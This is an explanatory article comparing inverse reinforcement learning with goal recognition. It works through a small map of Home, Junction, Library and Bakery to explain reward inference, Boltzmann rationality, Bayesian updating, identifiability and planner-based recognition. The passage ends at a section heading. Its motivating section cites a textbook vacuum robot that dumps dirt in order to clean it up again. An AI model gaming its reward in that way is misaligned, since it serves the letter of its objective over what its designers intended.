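# Inferring human objectives from demonstrations and from single plans

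## What is inferred in each case, and from what?

Two research traditions in artificial intelligence use computation to work out what a person wants from what the person does. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is used to infer a reward function from many recorded runs of a person's behaviour. The reward function gives each state or action a number according to how good it is for the person. Goal recognition is used to identify which goal, from a list of candidates, a single sequence of actions serves. For example, a household robot could use IRL to learn from a month of recordings of its owner cooking how to weigh speed against mess in the owner's kitchen. If the owner has just taken out flour and eggs, and the robot must fetch either the cake tin or the frying pan, it could use goal recognition to infer what the owner is making.

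### Why infer an objective at all?

People often do a bad job of writing objectives down, which is the obvious alternative to inferring them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines that pursue a purpose we did not really intend. It gives the example, from a standard textbook, of a vacuum robot rewarded for the action of cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again repeatedly. The software works correctly, but the reward function describes a different job from the one its author had in mind.

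For some tasks, nobody knows exactly what reward function to write. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where it is hard to state exactly how a driver weighs the various things they care about. Every trip still shows some such trade-off, for instance between speed and the distance to the next car, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the trade-off from the driver's behavior.

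Goal recognition is useful when a person could easily state their goal, such as getting to the library, but the machine has no chance to ask. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (Maynard, Duhamel and Kabanza, 2019) gives the example of a driver who has to predict what a pedestrian will do next. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) mentions robots that work beside people and systems that flag unusual behaviour.

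Learning what a person wants is also different from coming to want it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot may learn from its owner's morning routine that coffee is desirable, but it should help the owner get coffee rather than want coffee itself. They build this goal into their proposed assistance game, in which the human and the machine share the human's reward but only the human knows what it is.

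To infer an objective, someone still has to supply a list of candidate goals, the costs of actions, or a model of how people choose. A mistake in any of these can lead to the wrong objective, just as a mistake in a hand-written reward function can.

### A small map

Four places are enough to show how the definitions work: Home, a Junction, a Library and a Bakery. A person can travel between them as follows.

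- Home to the Junction, by tram: cost 2
- Home to the Library, on foot: cost 4
- Junction to the Bakery, on foot: cost 2
- Junction to the Library or back, on foot: cost 3

Each cost is a single number that combines whatever the traveller wants to avoid, including minutes, fares and effort. The lowest-cost route from Home to the Bakery is the tram and then the short walk, at 2 + 2 = 4. The only other route that visits no place twice goes through the Library and costs 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. The direct walk to the Library costs 4, while the route through the Junction costs 2 + 3 = 5. Both destinations therefore cost 4 to reach, but an efficient traveller leaves Home by tram for the Bakery and on foot for the Library.

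### States, rewards and policies

IRL usually describes a situation like this as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, which on the map is just the person's location. An *action* is something the person can do there. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and the action. Here every probability is 1, but an MDP could also include a tram that breaks down one time in ten and leaves the passenger at Home. The *reward function* gives a number for each action in each state.

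The last component is the *discount factor* γ, usually a number between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards. If the rewards of successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the person's total, or return, is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Suppose that each action's cost counts as a negative reward, and that a traveller gains 10 on reaching the desired place and stops there. With γ = 0.9, the return is −4 + 10 = 6 for the trip to the Library and −2 + 0.9 × (−2 + 10) = 5.2 for the trip to the Bakery. Both trips have a total cost of 4, but the Bakery's return is lower because that trip takes two steps, and the second step's cost and the reward of 10 are both discounted.

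A *policy* says what the person does, or with what probability, in every state. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches by trial and error for a policy with the highest expected return. IRL instead starts with the policy, or evidence about it, and looks for the reward function. The evidence is usually a set of *demonstrations*, which are recorded sequences of states and actions that the person's policy produced. For example, "at Home, walk, at the Library" is a demonstration.

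Demonstrations show a person's policy only in the places the person actually goes. For example, the policy of someone bound for the Library includes an action at the Junction (take the road to the Library), but the demonstrations won't show it if that person always walks directly to the Library and never passes through the Junction.

### Goals, costs and plans

Goal recognition uses the vocabulary of classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions whose effects are certain. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) defines a state as the set of facts that hold at one moment, and an action by the facts it requires, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. For example, taking the tram requires "at Home", makes "at the Junction" true and makes "at Home" false. Such an action is *deterministic*, meaning that it always has the same result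 when taken in the same state.

A planning problem has an *initial state*, a set of actions and a *goal*. The goal is a condition that should hold at the end, and it need not specify the whole state. For example, "at the Library" holds whether or not the person has an umbrella. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where the goal holds. Each action has a *cost*, and a plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs. A plan is optimal if no other plan for the same goal costs less, so several plans can be optimal. Unlike a policy, a plan specifies actions only for the states along its path, so the direct walk to the Library doesn't show what the person would do at the Junction.

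*Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (2022) translates a goal into a reward function in the simplest way, with a positive reward for reaching the goal and zero everywhere else. With a discount factor below 1, the imagined traveller prefers fewer steps but ignores their costs, and so would choose the one-step walk to the Library even if it cost 40. To account for costs, one has to include them as negative rewards, as in the calculation for γ = 0.9 above.

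### The two problems side by side

| | Inverse reinforcement learning | Goal recognition |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer sees | The person's whole policy, or many demonstrations | One sequence of actions, often with gaps or still unfinished |
| Does the observer know the dynamics? | Usually, or has runs that reveal them | Usually: what each action requires and changes |
| Does the observer know the costs? | No, they are part of the unknown reward function | Usually yes |
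| Does the observer have a list of candidate goals? | No, only a broad family of possible reward functions | Yes, a finite list |
| What the observer infers | A reward function, or a probability for each one | One goal, a set of goals, or a probability for each goal |
| What the answer is good for | Acting on the person's behalf in new situations; studying preferences | Anticipating the next step, helping with it, noticing anomalies |

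Both fields normally assume that how the environment works is already known. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) notes that IRL methods generally need this information, either explicitly as transition probabilities or implicitly through recorded runs, and mentions only partial exceptions.

Goal recognition usually takes the action costs as known, while IRL tries to learn them, since a cost is just a negative reward. Ramírez and Geffner set every cost to 1 unless they state otherwise, which makes the shortest plan the optimal one. They justify relying on costs by arguing that a rational person avoids plans that cost more than necessary, so the costs already indicate which actions the person is likely to take. This argument is reasonable as long as the costs are the person's own.

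Elhadad and colleagues describe a case where a recogniser's costs leave out something the person cares about. A person leaves home for either a grocery store to the northeast or work to the southeast. Two routes to the store take equally long, north then east or east then north, but the person nearly always goes north first because there is a park that way. One morning the person sets off due east. A recogniser that considers only travel times rates the store and the workplace about equally likely, even though its map and travel times are correct. Anyone who knew about the park would think the workplace more likely.

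IRL can represent such a preference, but it then has to search a much larger space. On the small map, a recogniser with two candidate goals chooses between two answers. An IRL method that allows a separate reward for each direction of travel has to estimate five numbers in addition to the values of the destinations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a model whose only unknown is the human's goal state as a special case of their own, in which any parameter of the reward function can be hidden.

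Some work falls between the two columns of the table. In *On Learning Action Costs from Input Plans*, Morales, Pozanco and colleagues (2024) assume that the observer has complete plans and knows the start and goal of each, and they look for action costs that would make the plans optimal. A navigation tool could use this to learn which roads drivers prefer from the routes they take. Goal recognition instead treats the costs as known and infers the goal. In *GRAIL*, Elhadad and colleagues use imitation learning, which copies a policy from demonstrations and need not recover a reward function. They train one policy for each candidate goal on earlier demonstrations, including any habits these show, and then check which policy best fits a new, unfinished run.

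### Where the two problems come from

Control engineers were the first to study the inverse problem. Kalaba and Bellman (1963) published on it in *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control*, and in 1964 Rudolf Kalman stated it generally as finding every performance measure for which a given control rule is optimal. He solved it for linear systems with quadratic losses and a single control variable. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the question into machine learning, and two years later Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell supplied the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They began, much as Kalman had, by characterising the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, still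 classes inverse reinforcement learning as a form of inverse optimisation. Plan recognition, the older and broader name for the work that includes goal recognition, developed separately. Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson presented it in 1978 as a meeting point of psychology and AI, and Kautz and Allen offered a generalised version in 1986. For decades most systems compared behaviour with a handcrafted library of plans or used algorithms unrelated to planning. In 2009 Ramírez and Geffner, who called plan recognition "planning in reverse", replaced the library with a description of the available actions and a list of possible goals, which allowed ordinary planning software to do much of the recognition.

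### Imperfect choices, Bayes' rule and identifiability

People do not always take the cheapest route, and an observer who assumed that they did would have no sensible response to a small detour. A common repair in both fields is to suppose that the person is *Boltzmann-rational*: the person chooses better options more often, with probability proportional to exp(β × value). The rationality parameter β says how reliably the person picks the better option. For a route, take the value to be minus the cost. Someone bound for the Library with β = 1 then chooses between a walk at 4 and a tram route at 5, and walks with probability

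e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.73.

With β = 0 the two options are equally likely, and with β = 5 the person walks more than 99 times in 100. The formula is convenient, but it models mistakes as random, whereas a fondness for parks is a regular habit. Elhadad and colleagues doubt that the formula captures many of the ways people depart from the optimum.

*Bayes' rule* turns such a model of choice into an inference about objectives. The probability of an objective after seeing the behaviour is proportional to its probability beforehand, the prior, times the probability that a person with this objective would behave that way. Maynard and colleagues describe the rule at work on a list of goals. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to the space of reward functions. Suppose that the Bakery and the Library are equally likely at first, that β = 1, and that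 the person boards the tram. A Bakery-goer does this with probability 0.993 (a cost of 4 against 9) and a Library-goer with probability 0.269 (5 against 4), so the probability of the Bakery becomes

0.5 × 0.993 / (0.5 × 0.993 + 0.5 × 0.269) ≈ 0.79.

The prior can easily outweigh evidence of this strength. If the person is known to visit the Library on nine days out of ten, the probability that they are going to the Bakery is only 0.29 after the same tram ride. Goal recognition systems often assume a uniform prior, which is a substantive claim that the person is equally likely to have each goal before any actions are observed.

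Finally, a quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited, error-free observation would determine it, perhaps up to harmless changes. Doubling every cost on the map is harmless in this sense for a person who always takes the cheapest route, because the cheapest routes stay the same. Take such a person, and let the observer know all the costs and that the destination is either the Bakery or the Library. The goal is then identifiable from the first step, since only a Bakery-goer takes the tram. Now let the observer know the destination, the Library, but not the cost w of the direct walk. Each time the person walks there, the observer learns only that

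w ≤ 2 + 3 = 5.

Observing the walk a thousand times reveals no more about the cost than observing it once, because a cost of 1 would have produced exactly the same behaviour as the true cost of 4.

Ng and Russell identified this degeneracy, in which a large set of reward functions all make the observed policy optimal, as a key issue for IRL. How much it matters depends on how the observer will use the inferred reward. Abbeel and Ng showed that their algorithm can produce a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's, measured by the expert's own reward function, even if it never recovers that function. Such a policy is enough for repeating the trip to the Library. But suppose a fare cut lowers the cost of the tram ride from 2 to 0.5, so that the route through the Junction costs 3.5, or a new road from Home to the Library adds a route that costs 3. The observer then needs to know whether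 the old walk cost 4 or 1, and the recorded trips do not show which.

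## How is a reward function computed from demonstrations?

The first IRL algorithms assume that the person always acts optimally. Later methods allow the person's choices to vary and use the frequency of each choice to estimate how strong the person's preferences are.

### Inequalities from an optimal policy

In the simplest case in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the observer knows the person's whole policy, the policy is optimal, and the reward depends only on the state. Call the action that the policy picks in each state "action 1", and write

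- R for the unknown rewards, a column with one number per state;
- P₁ for a table whose row for each state gives the probability of every next state if the person takes action 1 there, and Pₐ for the same table for any other action a;
- V for the value of each state, meaning the expected return from that state onwards;
- I for the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads, so V = R + γP₁V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action, in any state, leads somewhere better on average. The reward in the current state is the same whatever the person does next, so it drops out of the comparison, as Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, shows in a short proof. This leaves P₁V ≥ PₐV, or in terms of the rewards

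(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

With N states and k actions in each, these are N(k − 1) inequalities, and all of them are linear in R.

Take the small map without the Bakery. A person bound for the Library goes there from Home and from the Junction, and then stays. The alternatives are to take the tram at Home, to wait at the Junction, and to walk from the Library back to the Junction. With γ = 0.9, staying at the Library for ever is worth 10 times its reward, 10R(Library). Being at the Junction is worth R(Junction) + 9R(Library), because the person moves on one step later. In all three states the choice is between being at the Library next and being at the Junction next, so all three inequalities reduce to

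R(Library) ≥ R(Junction).

The reward at Home does not appear at all, and a reward of zero everywhere satisfies the condition.

To choose among the solutions, Ng and Russell pick a reward function that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. For each state, they take the gap in value between action 1 and the next-best action. They maximise the sum of these gaps, minus a penalty of λ times the total size of the rewards, while keeping every reward within fixed bounds. Without the bounds, the gaps could grow indefinitely, because doubling all the rewards doubles the gaps. This maximisation problem is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

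On the map, with bounds of −1 and 1 and any λ below 3, the computed rewards are 1 for the Library, −1 for the Junction and 0 for Home. But the person never showed any dislike of the Junction. Its −1 comes entirely from the rule for choosing among solutions, because a lower reward at the Junction widens the gap.

The inequalities also work poorly when a person's choices vary. Suppose the traveller sometimes walks from Home and sometimes takes the tram. If both actions are optimal, the inequality must hold in both directions, so the Library and the Junction must have equal rewards. Someone who walks 73 times in 100 then appears indifferent between the two, just like someone who walks 50 times in 100.

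### Matching feature counts

Driving has too many states for the observer to estimate a separate reward for each. Abbeel and Ng instead describe a state by k *features*, numbers between 0 and 1 that record, for example, whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit another car. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum θ·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and θ lists the unknown weights, whose absolute values add up to at most 1. A policy's expected return is then θ·μ, where μ lists the average discounted total of each feature under that policy.

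Two policies with the same feature totals therefore earn the same return, whatever the weights are. If the totals of a learned policy lie within a distance ε of the expert's totals μ_E, the returns differ by at most ε:

|θ·μ − θ·μ_E| ≤ ‖θ‖ ‖μ − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

This is why their algorithm need not find the expert's reward function. It averages the features over the demonstrations to estimate μ_E, begins with an arbitrary policy, and repeats the following steps:

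1. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
2. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
3. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find an optimal policy for these weights, and add it to the collection.

When the algorithm finishes, a designer can inspect the collected policies and choose one by hand. Alternatively, the algorithm can mix the policies by drawing one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature totals close to the expert's. The argument does not require the expert to be optimal. If the true reward is not exactly a weighted sum of the features, the guarantee weakens only in proportion to the largest error in that approximation.

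Suppose a person makes 100 trips from Home to the Library, 73 on foot and 27 by tram. A mixture that picks "always walk" with probability 0.73 and "always take the tram" with probability 0.27 matches the observed features. These probabilities are properties of the mixture, not of any reward function, so the algorithm reproduces the habit without estimating how much the person prefers to walk.

### Maximum entropy, and what 73 walks in 100 measure

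Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave every route a probability instead of mixing policies. In general, many distributions over routes produce the same average feature counts. They choose the one with the highest entropy, which is the most evenly spread, because any other would favour some routes for reasons that the features do not supply. When actions are deterministic, the result is

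P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ),

where ζ is a route, f_ζ counts each feature along it, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is Boltzmann-rational choice among whole routes, with β folded into the weights.

The best-fitting weights are those that make the demonstrations most probable. To find them, the computer climbs the log-likelihood, whose slope, or gradient, has a simple form:

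gradient = observed feature counts − expected feature counts under the current weights.

When actions are deterministic, this climb cannot get stuck on a false peak.

For the 100 trips a single feature is enough, with a count of 1 for the tram route and 0 for the walk. At θ = 0 the model predicts 50 tram trips in 100. The person made 27, so the gradient is 0.27 − 0.50 = −0.23 and θ must fall. At θ = −0.5 the model predicts about 38 tram trips and the gradient is −0.11. At θ = −0.99 it predicts 27, and the climb ends. The formula for Boltzmann choice gives the same answer directly:

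β × (cost of tram route − cost of walk) = ln(73/27) ≈ 0.99.

This agrees with the map, where the routes cost 5 and 4, if β = 1. It agrees equally well with β = 2 and a cost difference of 0.5, since the frequencies determine only the product of β and the cost difference. To express costs in familiar units, an observer has to fix one cost. Ziebart and colleagues fixed the speed of driving on an interstate at 65 miles per hour and converted every other cost to seconds.

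More trips between the same two places make this one number more precise, but they do not show where it comes from. Suppose that the observer wants to know separately how much the person minds a tram ride, t, and ten minutes of walking, m, both multiplied by β. The direct walk to the Library takes 40 minutes, and the walks from the Junction take 30 minutes to the Library and 20 to the Bakery. The Library trips then show only that

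(t + 3m) − 4m = t − m ≈ 0.99,

and infinitely many pairs of t and m satisfy this. Now add 1,000 trips to the Bakery, 993 by tram and 7 entirely on foot by way of the Library. They show that

9m − (t + 2m) = 7m − t ≈ ln(993/7) ≈ 4.95.

The two equations together give m ≈ 0.99 and t ≈ 1.99, close to the map's costs of 1 and 2. So the observer needs varied trips as well as many of them.

The number of routes on a real road network grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can list them all. Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination, computing for each place the total of exp(reward) over all routes from there to the destination. On the map this total is e⁻³ at the Junction and e⁻⁴ + e⁻²e⁻³ ≈ 0.0251 at Home. The direct walk contributes e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.0183, a share of 0.73 of the Home total. A forward pass then uses such shares to compute how often the traveller visits each place,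 which gives the expected feature counts. When actions have random results, the method needs an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

They tested the method on 12 weeks of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. They described routes by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and assumed that the weights are the same for every destination, so they could use all the trips to estimate them. On 7,403 trips kept out of training, the predicted route shared on average 78.8% of its distance with the real one. Predicting the fastest route achieved 72.4%, and a maximum-margin method 75.3%. The next best learned model, at 77.7%, used weights learned from a model in which drivers choose one action at a time. The gain over that model is small but statistically significant.

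The difference between choosing routes and choosing actions matters more when a fork leads to further forks. Suppose three equally good routes run from A to B, and two share their first stretch. Under maximum entropy, each route has probability 1/3. If the person instead chooses action by action, according to the best route available after each action, the two possible first steps are equally attractive, so the separate route has probability 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each. If a person actually picks each route a third of the time, an observer who fits this second model will conclude that the person dislikes the separate route.

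### One trip, and what the prior does

Suppose that the observer has seen a single trip, on foot. Write x for β times the cost difference between the routes. The probability of the observed walk is

1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

which rises towards 1 as x grows and never reaches a peak. Whatever value the observer proposes, a larger one fits better, so no finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists. The same happens after ten walks and no tram ride, although small values of x then become much less plausible. Only when the person has used both routes do the frequencies settle on a finite number.

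Bayesian IRL gives a usable answer in either case. For Ramachandran and Amir, Bayes' rule takes this form:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × the product over observed steps of exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b)).

Here Q(s, a) is the return, under the candidate reward function R, from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally. The sum runs over every action b available in s. This is the action-by-action model just described. On the small map it gives the same probabilities as maximum entropy, because a trip from Home to the Library has only one fork.

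When there is only one trip, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the observer's prior for x is a normal distribution centered on 0. After one trip, the most probable value of x is 0.40 if the prior's standard deviation is 1, and 1.04 if it is 2. After the 100 trips, the two priors give nearly the same value, 0.95 and 0.98.

A single walk indicates that the person probably prefers walking, while the proportion of walks over many trips also indicates how strong the preference is. This is the main difference between learning from one run and learning from many. An observer with only one run must get the strength from a prior or from costs the observer already knows.

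A Bayesian method also produces a distribution over reward functions, so a helper can see which rewards remain uncertain, but computing this distribution is slow. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits reward functions in proportion to their probability. Each proposed reward function requires new Q-values, so the algorithm has to solve the planning problem again. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces this computation with ValueWalk, an algorithm that moves mainly through the space of Q-values, because computing rewards from Q-values takes much less computation than computing Q-values from rewards.

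### The same estimates in economics

Economists began fitting models of this kind in the 1980s, under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. They explain the 27 tram trips differently, by assuming that each morning the traveller adds a private "shock" to the value of each route, perhaps because of rain or a sore foot, and takes the route with the highest total. The economist cannot see the shocks and knows only their distribution. If they are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the choice frequencies exactly match the Boltzmann formula.

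Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves the equivalence for whole sequences of choices. One model has Gumbel shocks with mean zero and a scale of 1. The other rewards the person for varying their actions, with a bonus equal to the entropy of the choice in each state. For the same rewards and discount factor, both models produce the same policy and the same distribution of trips. In both, the value of a state with several options is log Σ exp(Q), which is higher than the value of the best option. Two equally good routes with value v are worth v + 0.69 together, since the traveller has two chances of a favourable shock. This extra value restores the probability of 1/3 for each of the three routes from A to B.

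No number of recorded trips can distinguish the two explanations, but which one is true affects what a good assistant would have suggested. If the shocks are real, the tram was the better choice on those 27 mornings and the assistant would have suggested it, but if the variation is error, it would have suggested walking every time.

The algorithms also correspond. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) compares a later version of maximum-entropy IRL with the nested fixed-point method of the economist John Rust. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, both methods have the same gradient, which is the observed feature counts minus the expected ones. Both also solve the full decision problem at every gradient step.

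Economists can avoid that computation. Hotz and Miller (1993) first estimate how often people choose each action in each state, directly from the data, and use those frequencies to approximate the values. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002) repeat the procedure with improved frequencies, usually for fewer than ten rounds. If the first estimate is close enough, the repeated procedure reaches the same answer as Rust's method.

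Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think the two fields differ mainly in how they use the rewards. Economists use them to predict how people would respond to untried policies. One team estimated Danish car owners' preferences under high taxes on new cars, then simulated the effect of lower taxes. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the rewards to train software. For Google Maps, engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and Rawat and Rust report that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

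### How error falls with the number of demonstrations

For 73 walks and 27 tram rides, the estimate of 0.99 has a standard error of √(1/73 + 1/27) ≈ 0.23 by the usual formula, and a 95% range of roughly 0.55 to 1.44. Ten trips split 7 to 3 would give a range from −0.5 to 2.2, which includes negative values, meaning a preference for the tram. The observer needs about four times as many trips to halve the standard error.

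Abbeel and Ng proved a guarantee with the same pattern for the return of the learned policy. To come within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. With 10 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 12,000. That is a lot for a modest guarantee, since no return can exceed 10 in their setting, but the bound covers the worst case.

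*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies entropy-regularised IRL, the version with a bonus for varied actions. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the predicted distribution of trips is from the real one. The paper proves that the excess KL divergence, beyond the best that the chosen features allow, falls as 1/n in the number of demonstrations n, whereas earlier guarantees for the excess error fell only as 1/√n. The squared error in the weights also falls as 1/n, so the error in the weights still falls as 1/√n, as in the tram example.

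The proof assumes that the runs are independent and of limited length, that the reward is a weighted sum of bounded features, that no two sets of weights produce the same behaviour, and that n exceeds a threshold. The demonstrations don't have to cover every state. The person doesn't have to fit the model exactly either, but if they don't, the estimate approaches the best-fitting weights, which may not describe what the person wants.

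The theorem gives less weight to errors that hardly affect behaviour. With two routes and β = 1, the weight is the product of their probabilities, here 0.73 × 0.27 ≈ 0.20. If the split were 99 to 1, the weight would be about 0.01, and the standard error of the preference after 100 trips would rise from 0.23 to about 1. Strong preferences are harder to measure than mild ones because the observer rarely sees the person choose the other option.

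Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, for deterministic actions and a correct model, no method can reduce the squared weight error faster than the 1/n rate, apart from logarithmic factors. They leave open whether any practical algorithm achieves the best possible accuracy when actions have random results.

Without a short list of features, learning can be much slower. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, allow the long-run value of each action to be any sufficiently smooth function of a state with d continuous coordinates. They observe a single run of N steps, so N counts individual choices, not demonstrations. They assume that the influence of the starting point fades at a steady rate and that no action is ever too improbable. Many reward functions fit the same policy, so they pick one by a fixed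 rule and measure how far their estimate is from it.

Apart from logarithmic factors, their squared error falls as N to the power −2s/(2s + d), where s measures smoothness. For s = 1, halving the squared error takes 4 times as much data with two coordinates (d = 2) and 64 times as much with ten (d = 10). A matching lower bound shows that no estimator can improve this power of N. If a fixed number of parameters can describe the person's policy exactly, the squared error again falls roughly as 1/N. A short list of features can therefore greatly reduce the data needed, provided it includes what the person cares about.

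## How is a goal inferred from one plan?

Since 2009, many goal recognition systems have used ordinary planners to judge how well each candidate goal explains the actions seen so far. The planner calculates how much effort the observed actions would add to reaching each goal, and goals with little added effort become more likely. Faster methods skip the planning and check which necessary steps towards each goal the person has already completed.

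### The problem, stated formally

In 2009, Ramírez and Geffner defined a goal recognition problem by three parts:

- a planning domain, which consists of the possible facts, the initial state, and the available actions with their costs;
- a set of candidate goals, each of them a set of facts;
- an observation sequence O, which lists the observed actions in order.

The observer may have missed some actions, so a plan *satisfies* O if it contains all the observed actions in the observed order, with any number of other actions before, between or after them. For example, the plan a, b, c, d, e, a satisfies the observations b, d, a. It does not satisfy b, d, c, because its only c comes before d. On the small map, an observer might see only the walk from the Junction to the Bakery, and the planner would fill in the person's route to the Junction.

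The usual definition also requires the true goal to be on the list, as Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues (2024) note in *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming*. If someone takes the tram to meet a friend at the Junction, but the list contains only the Bakery and the Library, the methods below will still choose one of those two.

*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) describes older systems in which a plan library breaks each plan down into simpler actions. The recogniser fits the observed actions into this structure, much as a parser fits words into a sentence. A planner can instead construct plans when the recogniser needs them. This helps most when a person pursues two goals at once, such as borrowing a book and buying bread. The designer of a plan library has to work out how the two plans combine, whereas a planner only needs a goal in which the person has both the book and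 the bread.

### Keeping the goals that fit an optimal plan

The 2009 method assumes that the person is perfectly rational. It keeps a candidate goal G if at least one optimal plan for G satisfies the observations, and discards it otherwise. Write c(G) for the cost of the cheapest plan for G, and c(G, O) for the cost of the cheapest plan for G that satisfies O. The test is then

c(G, O) = c(G).

In other words, the observed actions must not cost the person anything extra.

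To compute c(G, O), Ramírez and Geffner turn the observations into additional goals. For each observed action, they add a new fact recording that the action has happened in its turn. They also add a copy of the action, which makes this fact true and which the person can take only after the previous observation's fact is true. Any plan that reaches G and all the new facts must satisfy O.

After the tram ride on the small map, the Bakery passes the test because the minimum plan cost is 4 with or without the requirement to take the tram. The Library fails because that requirement raises its minimum plan cost from 4 to 5.

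A larger example comes from Blocks World, a standard planning puzzle in which a robot hand stacks blocks. With six lettered blocks, the candidate goals are towers that spell "year", "yeast" and "tray", and each takes 14 moves to build. The observed moves fit a 14-move plan for "tray", but any plan for "year" or "yeast" that includes them would take more than 14, so "tray" is the only candidate left.

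In tests with about 20 candidate words, observing one action (10% of the plan) left 10.3 candidates on average, observing half the plan left 2.1, and observing the whole plan left 1.2. The exact computation took 20 to 24 minutes per problem. An approximation that estimates costs without searching for a plan took about 0.4 seconds. The goals it kept overlapped with the exact answer by 74% to 94%, depending on how much of the plan was observed.

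The method fails if the person takes even a small detour. Suppose the observer sees someone take the tram and then walk from the Junction to the Library. The lowest-cost Library plan with these two actions has a cost of 5, compared with 4 for the direct walk. The lowest-cost Bakery plan with them goes back through the Junction and has a cost of 2 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 10, compared with 4 without the detour. The method therefore rejects both goals and returns no answer, even though the person is standing in the Library.

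### Two planner runs for each goal

A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced this yes-or-no test with a probability. For each candidate goal, they run a planner twice. The first run finds c(G, O), the cost of the cheapest plan that satisfies the observations. The second finds c(G, not O), the cost of the cheapest plan that does not satisfy them. The difference is

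Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, not O).

The planner needs no changes. Each observed action makes its own extra fact true, but only if the previous observation's fact is already true. The last fact therefore becomes true exactly when a plan has included all the observed actions in order. Adding this fact to the goal gives the first planning problem, and adding its negation gives the second.

To turn costs into probabilities, Ramírez and Geffner assume Boltzmann-rational choice. The probability of satisfying the observations is proportional to exp(−β c(G, O)), and the probability of not satisfying them is proportional to exp(−β c(G, not O)). Since the two must add up to 1,

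P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ(G, O))).

Bayes' rule then combines this likelihood with the prior.

Here is the whole calculation for the tram ride, with β = 1 and equal priors:

| | Bakery | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plan with the tram ride | 4 | 5 |
| Cheapest plan without it | 9 | 4 |
| Cost difference Δ | −5 | 1 |
| Probability of the tram ride, given the goal | 0.993 | 0.269 |
| Probability of the goal, given the tram ride | 0.79 | 0.21 |

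These are the same probabilities as in the earlier example of Bayes' rule, but a planner can now find the costs on maps with too many routes to list. The Library, which the 2009 method ruled out, still has a probability of 0.21.

The result depends on β, which the observer cannot estimate from a single tram ride. With β = 0.5 the Bakery's probability is 0.71, and with β = 5 it is 0.993, which is close to the 2009 method's result. Ramírez and Geffner treat β as a positive constant.

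The new method also handles the detour. When the person gets off the tram and walks to the Library, Δ is 5 − 4 = 1 for the Library and 10 − 4 = 6 for the Bakery. With β = 1, the Library's probability rises from 0.21 to 0.99.

Ramírez and Geffner illustrate this tolerance with a walker on an 11 × 11 grid who has six possible destinations, A to F. A straight move has length 1 and a diagonal move has length √2. The walker wanders before reaching E, and the path is not the shortest route to any of the six, so the 2009 method would discard them all. Under the 2010 method, A, B and C are the most likely destinations during the first three steps, C and D after step 7, and E alone after step 11. After step 6, the walker's path so far has made the route to A about 3.2 longer than it would otherwise be, and the route to C only about 0.8 longer. With β = 1 and equal priors, C is then between seven and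 eight times as likely as A.

### Why the second run must avoid the observations

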